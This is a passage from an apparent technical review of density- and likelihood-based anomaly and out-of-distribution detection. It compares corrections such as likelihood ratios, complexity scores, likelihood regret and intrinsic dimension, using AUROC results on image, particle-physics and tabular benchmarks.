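Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider search for unknown particles among huge numbers of ordinary collisions. They can usually describe a collision in several sensible ways. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of description affects which collisions look anomalous. They simulated collisions that produce two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. One flow learned the density of the two jet masses, and another learned the density of their logarithms, a common form of preprocessing. Each flow selected the 1% of ordinary collisions it scored as most anomalous. The two selections overlapped by only about 20%.

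This happens for the same reason that the order of the payments changed. Taking logarithms of the two masses multiplies the density by their product, so collisions with heavy jets look more normal than before.

Kasieczka and colleagues also constructed an extreme two-dimensional case, drawing each coordinate from N(0,1) for normal data and from N(1,1) for anomalies. A flow and an autoencoder both detected the anomalies reasonably well. When they replaced each value with its cumulative probability under the normal data, both methods failed to find the anomalies. When they instead replaced each value x with tanh(x + 2), which squeezes large values together, both methods ranked the anomalies as more normal than the normal data.

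A third method gave the same results in all three versions. It was a classifier trained to tell a sample of normal data from a mixed sample in which 10% of the inputs were anomalies, without labels for individual inputs. If the mixed sample contains a share λ of anomalies, the ratio of its density to that of the normal data is

(1 − λ) + λ r(x)

This increases with r(x), so an ideal classifier of this kind ranks inputs as well as the likelihood ratio does. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) explains two limits of this approach. The normal inputs in the two samples must come from the same distribution, or the classifier learns how those normal inputs differ instead. If the mixed sample contains no anomalies, the classifier has nothing to learn and fits random fluctuations.

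New physics may appear in dense regions rather than sparse ones. A new particle often shows up as a slight excess of collisions at a particular mass, in a range where ordinary collisions are also common. The number of collisions is then unusual, but no single collision is. Stein, Seljak and Dai (2020), in *Unsupervised in-distribution anomaly detection of new physics through conditional density estimation*, designed a method to look for such excesses in high-density regions. In a blind challenge with a million simulated collisions, the method found a new particle that appeared in only about 800 of them (0.08%).

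### Does every detector need an assumption?

A defender of density can reply that it is no worse than its rivals, because every detector assumes something about anomalies. Amram and colleagues cite a proof that supports this premise, showing that no statistical test can be sensitive to all possible departures from the distribution of normal data. They recommend running several methods with different assumptions.

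Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask which assumptions are enough to make detection possible. Assuming that normal data and anomalies never overlap is not enough, because infinitely many pairs of distributions would still fit any finite training set. Detection becomes possible if the two are always more than a known distance τ apart. The detector then ignores density and accepts exactly the inputs within τ of a training example, because these are the only inputs that cannot be anomalies given the training data.

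Two other assumptions suffice when the distributions don't overlap. One is that either distribution has a density that changes smoothly enough. The other is that the normal data have a density and fill a region without dents or holes. In general, the number of examples needed varies with the distribution, so a user can't always fix it in advance.

These results count against the invariance principle. Distributions that don't overlap remain separate under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates, but assuming they don't overlap isn't enough for detection. The assumptions that make detection possible involve distance, smoothness or shape, which a change of coordinates can alter. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore give reason to accept Le Lan and Dinh's conclusion that detection needs prior knowledge, but to reject the principle that led them to it.

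Another reply is that the representation can supply the prior knowledge. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, an exact model gives each dog breed a probability of 1 in 2,000 and each cat breed 1 in 20. Every dog then looks more abnormal than every cat because its breed is 100 times less probable, which doesn't help someone looking for animals that are neither. A model that records only the species gives dogs and cats the same score.

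The argument from coordinates does not apply to discrete data, such as whole pixel levels or words. As Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, recoding such data does not change their probabilities. But someone still has to choose the categories, as in the breeds example, and in text the way a program splits sentences into units affects the probabilities. For continuous data, even if a representation keeps only the relevant information, stretching one of its axes can still reorder the densities. Li and colleagues make a similar point about typicality. The centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highly atypical when judged by its distance from the origin, but perfectly typical when judged by the average of its coordinates.

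One can also reject the principle when the coordinates have a physical meaning. An engineer monitoring temperature has good reason to treat a 10-degree difference as larger than a 1-degree difference, and no reason to consider a map that swaps two arbitrary readings. Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely design features to mislead a detector.

However, there are often several physically meaningful variables to choose from. Amram and colleagues consider two quantities related by y = z². If y has a density proportional to exp(−ky), it is densest at zero, but the density of z is proportional to z exp(−kz²), which is zero there. Kinetic energy and speed are related in this way, up to a constant factor, and neither is the more natural quantity to measure. The same problem arises with jet mass and its logarithm.

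Many researchers accept this limitation and use density anyway. *Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps* (2025), a study of maps of how gravity distorts the images of distant galaxies, accepts that no test statistic is optimal without a model of the anomaly, but argues that density is the most direct generic choice. Density also seems to suit typical tabular data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* reports competitive results from a flow's likelihood after only a linear rescaling, which doesn't change the ranking by exact density.

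Amram and colleagues prefer methods based on density ratios when physicists have a reliable reference sample or can construct an approximate one. They still recommend outlier detection when physicists can do neither, and for systems that must pick out unusual collisions as they happen. Kasieczka and colleagues advise that physicists who use outlier detection should test its sensitivity in several coordinate systems, since no coordinate system is best for every kind of new particle.

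## Which corrections to the likelihood work, and at what cost?

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for ranking inputs is the density of anomalies divided by the density of normal data. A user with only normal data doesn't know the density of anomalies, so some corrections substitute another distribution for it. Others combine the likelihood with a second measurement, or use the trained model without its likelihood. Most corrections fix at least some of the well-known cases where anomalies receive higher likelihoods than normal data, but several do worse than plain likelihood on pairs of datasets where it already worked.

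### Ratios against a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to recognize DNA from bacteria that were unknown when a model was trained. They trained a recurrent network on 250-letter sequences from ten classes of bacteria. Its likelihood separated these classes from more recently discovered ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. Similarly, the likelihood of greyscale images rose with the share of black pixels (correlation 0.85).

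Their correction subtracts the log-likelihood under a second model, called the background model:

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

The background model has the same architecture but trains on copies of the normal data in which some letters or pixels, usually 10% to 20%, have been randomly replaced. This is meant to destroy distinctive patterns while preserving general statistics. If an input consists of independent background and foreground parts, and both models score the background equally well, the background's contribution to the two scores cancels.

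Suppose the background of a clothing image contributes −300 to the log-likelihood under both models, while the garment contributes −700 under the main model and −900 under the background model. A digit's background contributes −200 and its strokes −400 under both. Under the main model, the digit has the higher log-likelihood (−600 compared with −1,000), but its log-likelihood ratio is 0 and the clothing image's is 200, so the digit looks more abnormal when scored by the ratio.

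With PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC against MNIST from 0.089 to 0.994, and with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931. The improvement on DNA sequences was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755.

The method needs a second model, trained on inputs that have been damaged by a suitable amount. Ren and colleagues chose the amount using anomalies separate from the test set, such as NotMNIST letters for the clothing model, though they report that simulated anomalies can also be used.

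How well the ratio works also depends on the type of damage. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and tested the ratio on CelebA faces of varying brightness. With random pixel noise as the damage, the AUROC was 0.010 for very dark faces and 0.870 for very bright ones. With blurring, it was 0.941 for the dark faces and 0.004 for the bright ones.

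The method also may not work by approximating a ratio of true densities. An ideal classifier trained to tell normal inputs from damaged copies would rank inputs the same way as that ratio. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier this way on clothing images, and its AUROC for separating them from digits was 0.455. The success of the two density models therefore seems to depend on how they behave on inputs unlike anything in their training data.

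*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets both the background model and a local image model, which predicts each pixel only from nearby ones, as proxies for the distribution of anomalies. A local model can play this role because, in Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh's measurements, the full model improved on the local one most for the normal data.

### Subtracting the compressed file size

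Serrà and colleagues avoid training a second model by using an ordinary lossless image compressor. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

where L(x) is the size of the compressed file in bits, divided by the number of dimensions D. Higher scores are more abnormal. A file of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so this is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a general-purpose background model.

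Suppose a model trained on photographs uses 3.5 bits per dimension to encode a photograph and 2.4 to encode a house number, while the compressor uses 4.3 and 2.6. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives a score of −0.8 for the photograph and −0.2 for the house number. Both use fewer bits on the house number, but the model saves more bits relative to the compressor on the photograph.

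For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, correcting the likelihood with FLIF, a modern compressor, raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. The AUROC reached 1.000 on single-colour images, digits and clothing. Detailed images also became easier to detect, and the AUROC against CelebA rose from 0.621 to 0.863. The gains were smaller with PixelCNN++, and on TinyImageNet the AUROC fell from 0.642 to 0.589.

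The method has no numerical settings, but the user must choose a compressor. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC against MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. JPEG2000 was better than FLIF in some other tests, so the best choice depends on the data.

On SVHN, file size alone could provide most of the detection performance. Serrà and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.077 when large files count as abnormal, so counting small files as abnormal would give 0.923. The same rule would give only 0.586 on CelebA, where likelihood gives 0.621 and the combined score gives 0.863. The useful information for faces is therefore in the difference between likelihood and file size.

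Both kinds of ratio share a weakness that follows from simple arithmetic. *Resultant* (2024) calculates how subtracting a background model changes the gap between the average score of normal inputs and that of unfamiliar ones:

change in gap = E_unfamiliar[log p_θ₀(x)] − E_normal[log p_θ₀(x)]

The correction widens the gap in average score between normal and unfamiliar inputs only if the background model gives the unfamiliar inputs a higher average likelihood. That is likely when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the normal ones, as in the well-known cases where the uncorrected model gives unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. When the unfamiliar images are more complex, the correction narrows a gap that already favoured the normal images.

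### Ensemble variance

Choi, Jang and Alemi, who reported the CIFAR-10 inversion in 2018, proposed training several models with different random starting points and scoring an input by

average of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

across the models, where lower values are more abnormal. The idea is that the models should agree about inputs like their training data and disagree elsewhere. For example, a photograph with an average log-likelihood of −7,000 and a standard deviation of 20 scores −7,400. A house number with an average of −5,000 and a standard deviation of 60 scores −8,600, because the variance outweighs its higher likelihood.

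The average ranks inverted pairs wrongly, so the correction comes from the variance. The balance between the two parts is somewhat arbitrary, because measuring log-likelihood in bits instead of nats would give the variance 44% more weight relative to the average.

Serrà and colleagues list the ensemble method's original AUROCs as 1.000 against SVHN and 0.997 against CelebA for models trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.766 against MNIST for models trained on FashionMNIST. When Ren and colleagues used an ensemble of five PixelCNN++ models on FashionMNIST, the AUROC against MNIST was only 0.221. On DNA, the ensemble reached 0.628, compared with 0.626 for a single model. The method multiplies training compute by the number of models, and it fails when the models make the same mistake.

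### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, developed a score for VAEs. Likelihood regret is the amount by which a VAE's lower bound on log-likelihood rises when one optimizes the encoder's proposed distribution over latent vectors for a particular input:

LR(x) = bound with the best proposal − bound with the encoder's proposal

Xiao and colleagues compute the regret by keeping the decoder fixed and training the encoder on the single test input for 100 steps. In the earlier one-dimensional VAE example, an input of 2 has a regret of 0.15, which is the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood.

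The likelihood cancels from this score because the bound equals log p(x) minus the KL divergence from the proposal to the correct distribution over latents, and optimization does not change log p(x). That leaves the encoder's error, which should be larger on unfamiliar inputs because the encoder was trained only on normal ones.

Likelihood regret raised the AUROC from 0.201 to 0.988 with FashionMNIST as the normal data and MNIST as the anomalies, and from 0.193 to 0.875 with CIFAR-10 as normal and SVHN as anomalous. It reached only 0.714 on CelebA. In the easy direction, with SVHN as normal and CIFAR-10 as anomalous, it scored 0.924, below the 0.982 of plain likelihood.

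Scoring each image took less than 0.3 seconds, about as long as estimating its likelihood. The method depends on the VAE's narrow latent layer, which limits how well the encoder can adapt to one image. When Xiao and colleagues also optimized the decoder, the AUROC against SVHN fell to 0.195, because the VAE could then fit any image.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues extended the idea to flows with a score called ROSE, which estimates how much one new input would change the model's weights. For each layer, they compute

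sᵀ F⁻¹ s

where s is the gradient of the input's log-likelihood with respect to the weights, and F is the average of s sᵀ over normal data. The matrix F is far too large to invert exactly, so they approximate it. Scoring then takes one backward pass through the network. In the test with CelebA faces of varying brightness, ROSE's AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.976.

### Several statistics at once

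A different approach treats the likelihood as one feature among several. In 2021, Morningstar and colleagues proposed fitting a second, much smaller density model to summary statistics of the normal data. If T₁(x), …, T_k(x) are the statistics and q is their fitted density, the score is

−log q(T₁(x), …, T_k(x))

This method flags unusually high or low likelihoods, as well as unusual combinations of ordinary values. The statistics can come from a model that is already trained, and fitting q requires only normal data. The method fails when an anomaly's statistics look normal both individually and in combination.

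Kim and Hyunsoo Yoon tested a later method of this kind, which fits a mixture of three Gaussians to two statistics, the latent term of a flow's likelihood and the PNG file size. When they trained Residual Flow, an invertible version of a residual network, on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.892 against SVHN but only 0.405 against CelebA. When they trained it on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.993. The method therefore corrected the inversion between CIFAR-10 and SVHN and still separated them well in the easier direction.

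How much the added statistic helps depends on the flow. With Residual Flow, a two-sided test that measures only how far the likelihood is from the average reached 0.887 against SVHN. With Glow, the same test reached only 0.493, while the mixture reached 0.874.

### Reconstruction from noise

Diffusion models offer a score that uses no likelihood. The detector adds noise to an input x, has the model remove it to produce x̂, and computes

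d(x, x̂)

where d measures how different the two images are. A model trained on photographs of animals should restore an animal better than a house number.

Kamkari and colleagues tested a version by Graham and others that uses LPIPS to measure the difference between an input and the diffusion model's restoration of it. LPIPS compares images through the internal features of a pretrained network. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, this version scored 0.876 against SVHN, compared with 0.064 for the diffusion model's likelihood. The method isn't fully unsupervised, because the pretrained network brings in information from outside the normal data. It also requires running the denoising process for each input, and it fails on unfamiliar images that the model restores accurately, as happened with textures in Li and colleagues' experiments.

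A flow can also have a reconstruction error, even though it is mathematically invertible, because of rounding errors in mapping an input to its latent vector and back. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) use this error in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*. Where the inverse is very steep, small rounding errors grow into visible differences. They argue that the flow is steep just outside the region of normal data, where its density changes abruptly.

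They increase the error further by moving the latent vector z before inverting the flow:

R(x) = ‖x − f⁻¹(z + λ ξ(z) z/‖z‖)‖

The size of ξ grows with the square of the difference between z's length and √D, the length typical of a D-dimensional Gaussian, so latent vectors of typical length hardly move. A test of length alone can miss anomalies. In five dimensions, for example, the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a typical length even though its first coordinate is unusually large. The reconstruction error depends on the whole vector, so it may still detect such an input. Osada and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.95 with ImageNet photographs as the normal data.

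### Likelihood with intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues base their detector on their explanation of the inversion, in which simple images can have high density in a region that holds almost no probability. The detector accepts an input only if it passes two thresholds:

log p(x) ≥ ψ_L and LID(x) ≥ ψ_LID

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the number of directions in which the model's distribution extends around an input x. The test rejects inputs with low likelihood, as usual, but also those with high likelihood and low LID.

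For a flow, they estimate the dimension from the Jacobian of the map from latent vectors to images. Its singular values measure how much the flow stretches or shrinks space in different directions, and the estimate is the number of singular values above a cutoff τ. In the earlier example of a sheet and a thread, the singular values would be 1, 1 and 0.0001 at the centre of the sheet, and 1, 0.0001 and 0.0001 at the centre of the thread. Any cutoff between 0.0001 and 1 gives a dimension of 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread.

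A diffusion model has no such Jacobian, but it estimates the gradient of the log-density. Close to a thin sheet of data, this gradient points towards the sheet, at right angles to it. Kamkari and colleagues make many slightly noisy copies of x and collect the gradients at these points in a matrix. The number of singular values above τ estimates the number of directions perpendicular to the data, and subtracting it from D gives the intrinsic dimension. For the sheet, all the gradients point along one axis, so the estimate is 3 − 1 = 2.

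No single τ worked on every dataset, so they chose τ for each one using only normal training data, without needing any anomalies. They estimated the dimension around some training images from the directions in which those images' nearest neighbours vary, then chose the τ that made the detector's estimates similar. Nearest neighbours couldn't replace the detector's own estimate, because an unfamiliar input has no similar training images around it.

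The method needs no second model or outside data, but scoring takes a lot of computation. The diffusion version needs more noisy copies than the image has dimensions, so a small colour photograph requires over 3,072 gradient evaluations. The flow version needs the singular values of a full Jacobian, which takes the kind of D³ computation that flow designers normally avoid.

On strongly inverted pairs, detection depends almost entirely on the dimension threshold, because anomalies have higher likelihoods than normal images and a minimum likelihood rejects the normal images first. But in a flow, the dimension isn't independent of the likelihood, because each very small singular value raises the density through the volume term and also lowers the dimension count. The dimension threshold therefore rejects images whose likelihood is high because the flow compresses space in many directions around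 them.

### Eight tasks

Kamkari and colleagues compared the methods on eight tasks, four of which had severe inversions with the flow. All flow-based scores used the same trained flow, and all diffusion-based scores used the same diffusion model. The table gives AUROC, with the eight-task average in the last row.

| Normal data → anomalies | Flow likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Dual threshold, flow | Diffusion reconstruction | Dual threshold, diffusion | Normalized autoencoder |
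|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| MNIST → Omniglot | 0.796 | 0.852 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 | 0.970 | 0.912 | 0.995 |
| FashionMNIST → Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.935 | 0.639 | 0.864 | 0.992 | 0.959 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 | 0.876 | 0.944 | 0.919 |
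| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 | 0.630 | 0.648 | 0.887 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.948 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.965 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The complexity correction, which subtracts compressed file size, improves detection on the best-known pair, CIFAR-10 to SVHN, but worsens it in the reverse direction. It raises the AUROC of a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN from 0.063 to 0.835. When the flow trains on SVHN instead, the correction lowers the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771 against CIFAR-10 and from 0.996 to 0.639 against CelebA. The likelihood ratio performs so much worse on the easy tasks that its average is below that of plain likelihood. A likelihood ratio designed for diffusion models also does well in only one direction, with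 an AUROC of 0.829 from CIFAR-10 to SVHN and 0.326 in reverse.

The formula in *Resultant* predicts this. Photographs compress less well than images of house numbers, so subtracting file size makes photographs look more normal, whichever dataset the model trained on. Kamkari and colleagues say that researchers often leave out the easy pairs because plain likelihood already handles them, which had hidden the problem. Users can't tell whether such a correction will help unless they know whether future anomalies will be simpler or more complex than the normal data.

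The dual threshold seems to avoid this trade-off, but the way Kamkari and colleagues measured it guarantees part of that result. A detector with two thresholds can reach the same false alarm rate with many different settings. For each rate, they took the setting that caught the most anomalies, then computed the area under the resulting curve (AUROC). Setting the dimension threshold so low that it rejects nothing leaves plain likelihood, so the dual threshold's AUROC can't be lower than that of likelihood. In three of the eight tasks, the two are exactly equal for the flow version.

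In practice, users must set both thresholds without seeing the anomalies. If each threshold rejects 5% of normal inputs, the combined detector rejects between 5% and 10% of them, even when one threshold does nothing to help detect anomalies. The dimension still carries useful information, since the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies was 0.936, compared with 0.063 for plain likelihood.

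Normalized autoencoders, which are trained with reconstruction error as the energy, have the highest average score in the table. Much of their lead comes from one task, CIFAR-10 to CelebA, where they score 0.887 and no other method exceeds 0.655. They need a model built for detection, whereas the dual threshold works with an existing generative model. Yoon and colleagues used known anomalies to choose the autoencoder's settings.

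### Why results differ between models

Xiao and colleagues had already found in 2020 that the complexity correction could worsen detection on easy dataset pairs. With Glow trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, they obtained an AUROC of 0.518, barely better than guessing, while Kamkari and colleagues obtained 0.771. With training on MNIST and testing against FashionMNIST, Xiao and colleagues obtained 0.633 and Kamkari and colleagues 0.945.

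The choice of model could explain differences of this size. The table compares both directions of the best-known pair across four models.

| Model | Tested by | Complexity, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Complexity, SVHN → CIFAR-10 | Ratio, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Ratio, SVHN → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.771 | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| Residual Flow | Kim and Yoon | 0.794 | 0.991 | 0.851 | 0.964 |
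| Glow | Kim and Yoon | 0.872 | 0.527 | 0.848 | 0.108 |
| VAE | Xiao and colleagues | 0.912 | 0.524 | 0.265 | 0.936 |

In Kim and Yoon's tests from SVHN to CIFAR-10, the complexity correction scored 0.991 with Residual Flow but 0.527 with Glow, although the PNG compressor was the same. Xiao and colleagues obtained a similar score with Glow, 0.518.

The correction is so sensitive because it subtracts one large quantity from another. Suppose photographs compress to 2 more bits per dimension than house numbers. If a flow trained on house numbers assigns photographs 3 more bits per dimension, they still score 1 bit higher after the correction, and the detector flags them. If another flow assigns them only 1.5 more, they score half a bit lower, and the detector ranks house numbers as more abnormal. Both flows would rank the two datasets correctly without the correction.

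The same arithmetic explains a failure that Xiao and colleagues found with VAEs. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10 detected random noise perfectly by likelihood, but the complexity correction reduced the AUROC to 0.032. The VAE used only 1.86 more bits per dimension for noise than for CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5.33 for Glow. The difference in file size between noise and photographs was larger than 1.86 bits per dimension, so the corrected score ranked noise as more normal than photographs.

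Residual Flow is the only model in the table that works well with both corrections in both directions, and this doesn't extend to other datasets. When Kim and Yoon trained Residual Flow on MNIST, its likelihood detected FashionMNIST with an AUROC of 0.979. The complexity correction lowered this to 0.341, and the likelihood ratio lowered it to 0.087. With Glow, the two corrections scored 0.971 and 0.988 respectively on the same task.

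### Noise scaled by similarity

In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection via Entropy Manipulation*, Kim and Yoon (2026) change the input instead of the score. Their method, called SPEM in a revised version of the paper, adds more noise to inputs that look less like the normal data, then computes the likelihood of the noisy input.

The method measures similarity with a ResNet-152, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. A memory bank stores its features for every normal training image. For a new input, λ is the highest cosine similarity to any stored image, where 1 means that two feature vectors point in the same direction. The score is

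log p(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, ((1 − λ)α)²) for each pixel value

The setting α controls the overall amount of noise, and most experiments use 0.4. At that value, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an input with a similarity of 0.9 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.6 receives 0.16.

Kim and Yoon tested ten pairs of datasets with Residual Flow. The table gives AUROC for four of them.

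| Normal data → anomalies | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise without the image | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

These results are much better than those of the other corrections, but they are due to the similarity score. Without a flow, the score equalled or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. SPEM also worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, whose amount depends on the image only through λ.

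Kim and Yoon acknowledge that the pretrained network gives their method, SPEM, information that the other scores lack, and they don't claim that it beats similarity alone. They present SPEM mainly as evidence that entropy governs the likelihoods of flows.

They also tested whether the flow helps when the similarity score is less reliable. They replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated normal images from anomalies only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. With a flow trained on SVHN, SPEM raised the AUROC to 0.816 against CIFAR-10, 0.819 against CIFAR-100 and 0.785 against CelebA, so the flow did help. But the flow's likelihood on images without added noise had scored at least 0.995 on all three pairs, so using that likelihood alone would have worked better.

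SPEM and similarity alone performed nearly equally in a test with altered digits. The normal data were MNIST digits, and the anomalies were MNIST digits altered in one of 15 ways, such as by fog, stripes or rotation. SPEM was slightly better on changes in brightness (0.992 compared with 0.983), and similarity alone was slightly better on changes in size (0.788 compared with 0.768). Neither detected rotated digits well (both about 0.62).

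## Do the scores work better on tables, learned features and text?

Most of the inversions described so far occur in small images, where a model has to fit thousands of closely related pixel values. Banks and factories more often have tables, in which each row holds a few dozen different measurements. Likelihood works better on tables, and also on images once a suitable pretrained network has converted them to features. Its results on text are mixed.

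### A plain flow on 47 tables

In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon tested how well a flow's uncorrected likelihood detects anomalies in tables. They used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public collection of anomaly detection benchmarks, to avoid selecting favourable ones. For each dataset, they trained on half of the normal rows and tested on the other half plus all the anomalies.

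They used NICE, an early constant-volume flow, so ranking rows by likelihood means ranking them by how close their latent vectors are to the origin. They compared it with 13 other detectors, six older and seven neural. The table shows NICE and five of the others.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean rank out of 14 | Ranked first or second | Ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE likelihood | 0.8575 | 3.74 | 40% of datasets | 6% |
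| DRL (neural) | 0.8363 | 5.04 | 21% | 9% |
| ICL (neural) | 0.8208 | 5.70 | 30% | 26% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.8169 | 6.11 | 17% | 26% |
| Isolation forest | 0.8014 | 6.23 | 19% | 21% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.7715 | 7.13 | 15% | 45% |

The flow's main advantage was that it rarely did much worse than the other detectors. Its lead on individual datasets could be tiny. For example, it had the highest AUROC on the credit card fraud data, 0.956, but five other detectors also exceeded 0.95.

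More elaborate methods did not help. RealNVP, which can scale values as well as shift them, averaged 0.848. The typicality test, which also flags unusually high likelihoods, averaged 0.818. It made little difference or made detection worse on nearly every table, which would make sense if anomalies in tables seldom receive unusually high likelihoods.

Kim, Phee and Yoon chose one group of settings for each detector by its AUROC averaged over the same 47 datasets, which requires anomaly labels that a user would not have. They also tried 27 combinations of settings for the flow but only five for local outlier factor, which compares the density around a row with the density around its neighbours. Local outlier factor did best with the largest number of neighbours they tried, so a larger number might have done better.

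Choosing the best settings separately for each dataset shrank the flow's lead over DRL from 0.021 to 0.010. The flow gained less from this tuning than the other neural detectors in the comparison, which suggests that it is less sensitive to its settings. All the main results assume training data without anomalies.

### When does a low AUROC count as an inversion?

The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one of the 47 tables, a dataset called "yeast", where it was 0.4652. Kim, Phee and Yoon do not count this as a case of what they call the "counterintuitive phenomenon", because they define it relative to other detectors. If A is the flow's AUROC and Aᵢ that of rival i, they require both of the following:

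- the share of rivals with Aᵢ > A is greater than β
- the smallest lead, Aᵢ − A, among those rivals is greater than γ

They set β to at least 8/13 and γ to at least 0.3 in their main analysis to separate a fault of the generative model from a task that is hard for every detector. The test from CIFAR-10 to SVHN meets the definition, because Glow scores about 0.06 and other methods exceed 0.9. On yeast, only seven of the 13 rivals beat the flow, one of them by 0.0002. Eight rivals also scored below 0.5, and the best reached only 0.6315.

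Under the second condition, a severe failure may not count. Suppose a flow has an AUROC of 0.10, twelve rivals have 0.95 and the thirteenth has 0.11. The smallest lead is 0.01, so the case does not count, although nearly every other detector works well. In the study, however, no rival beat the flow by more than 0.1663 on any table, so no table would meet the definition of failure even if it used the largest lead instead of the smallest.

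On data like yeast, the flow's ranking would still be slightly worse than guessing. Whether the ranking is usable depends on its absolute AUROC, although the relative definition helps to decide whether the flow is the cause of a poor result.

### Dimension and correlation

Kim, Phee and Yoon give two reasons why tables cause fewer problems than images. The first is that tables have fewer dimensions, usually below 100 in ADBench, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Their argument extends the entropy account, in which less varied inputs can receive higher likelihood even from an exact model. If unfamiliar inputs gain a little likelihood in each of many independent dimensions, the total gain grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while random variation grows only with its square root.

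Suppose normal data follow N(0,1) in every dimension and anomalies follow N(0, 0.8²), a 20% smaller spread. With the exact density, the AUROC is 0.43 in one dimension, 0.25 in ten and about 0.01 in 100, where the score almost always ranks an anomaly as more normal than a normal point. If the anomalies vary more than the normal data, extra dimensions improve detection.

To test this on images, they used independent component analysis to convert each image into a set of roughly independent numbers, then trained RealNVP on sets of different sizes.

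| Normal data → anomalies | AUROC with 1,024 components | AUROC with 30 components |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.862 |

Both kinds of result moved in the predicted direction. But the first three tasks were still inverted with 30 components, about as many as an ordinary table has columns, so low dimension cannot be the only reason the flow succeeds on tables.

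Evidence from real tables is also weak. On InternetAds, the widest dataset in the collection (1,555 features), the flow scored 0.875 with all the original features. It scored 0.818 when the data was compressed to 500 components, and 0.858 when only 90% of those components were kept.

In a further experiment, the flows failed in a way that the entropy account does not predict. The normal data and the anomalies followed Gaussians with equal spread but different centres, so an exact model would give the normal data a higher average likelihood. Yet the trained flows approached an AUROC of 0.5 as the number of dimensions rose into the thousands. This did not happen when the networks inside the flow used the hyperbolic tangent as their activation function instead, and Kim, Phee and Yoon did not see it in real data.

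Their second reason is that columns in a table are less closely related than pixels. They measure this by dividing the data's estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of features. The ratio is 0.4% for CIFAR-10, which has an estimated intrinsic dimension of 11 and 3,072 values per image, and 39% to 81% for four tables that they list. On images, flows fail because they learn local pixel correlations that also fit anomalies. A flow has fewer such general patterns to learn from a table whose columns are less predictable from one another.

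The flow ranked third or lower on 28 tables, and 82% of these had a ratio below one half. That figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding percentage for the other 19 tables. The study's conclusions also may not apply to genetic data, where a table can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated columns.

### From pixels to learned features

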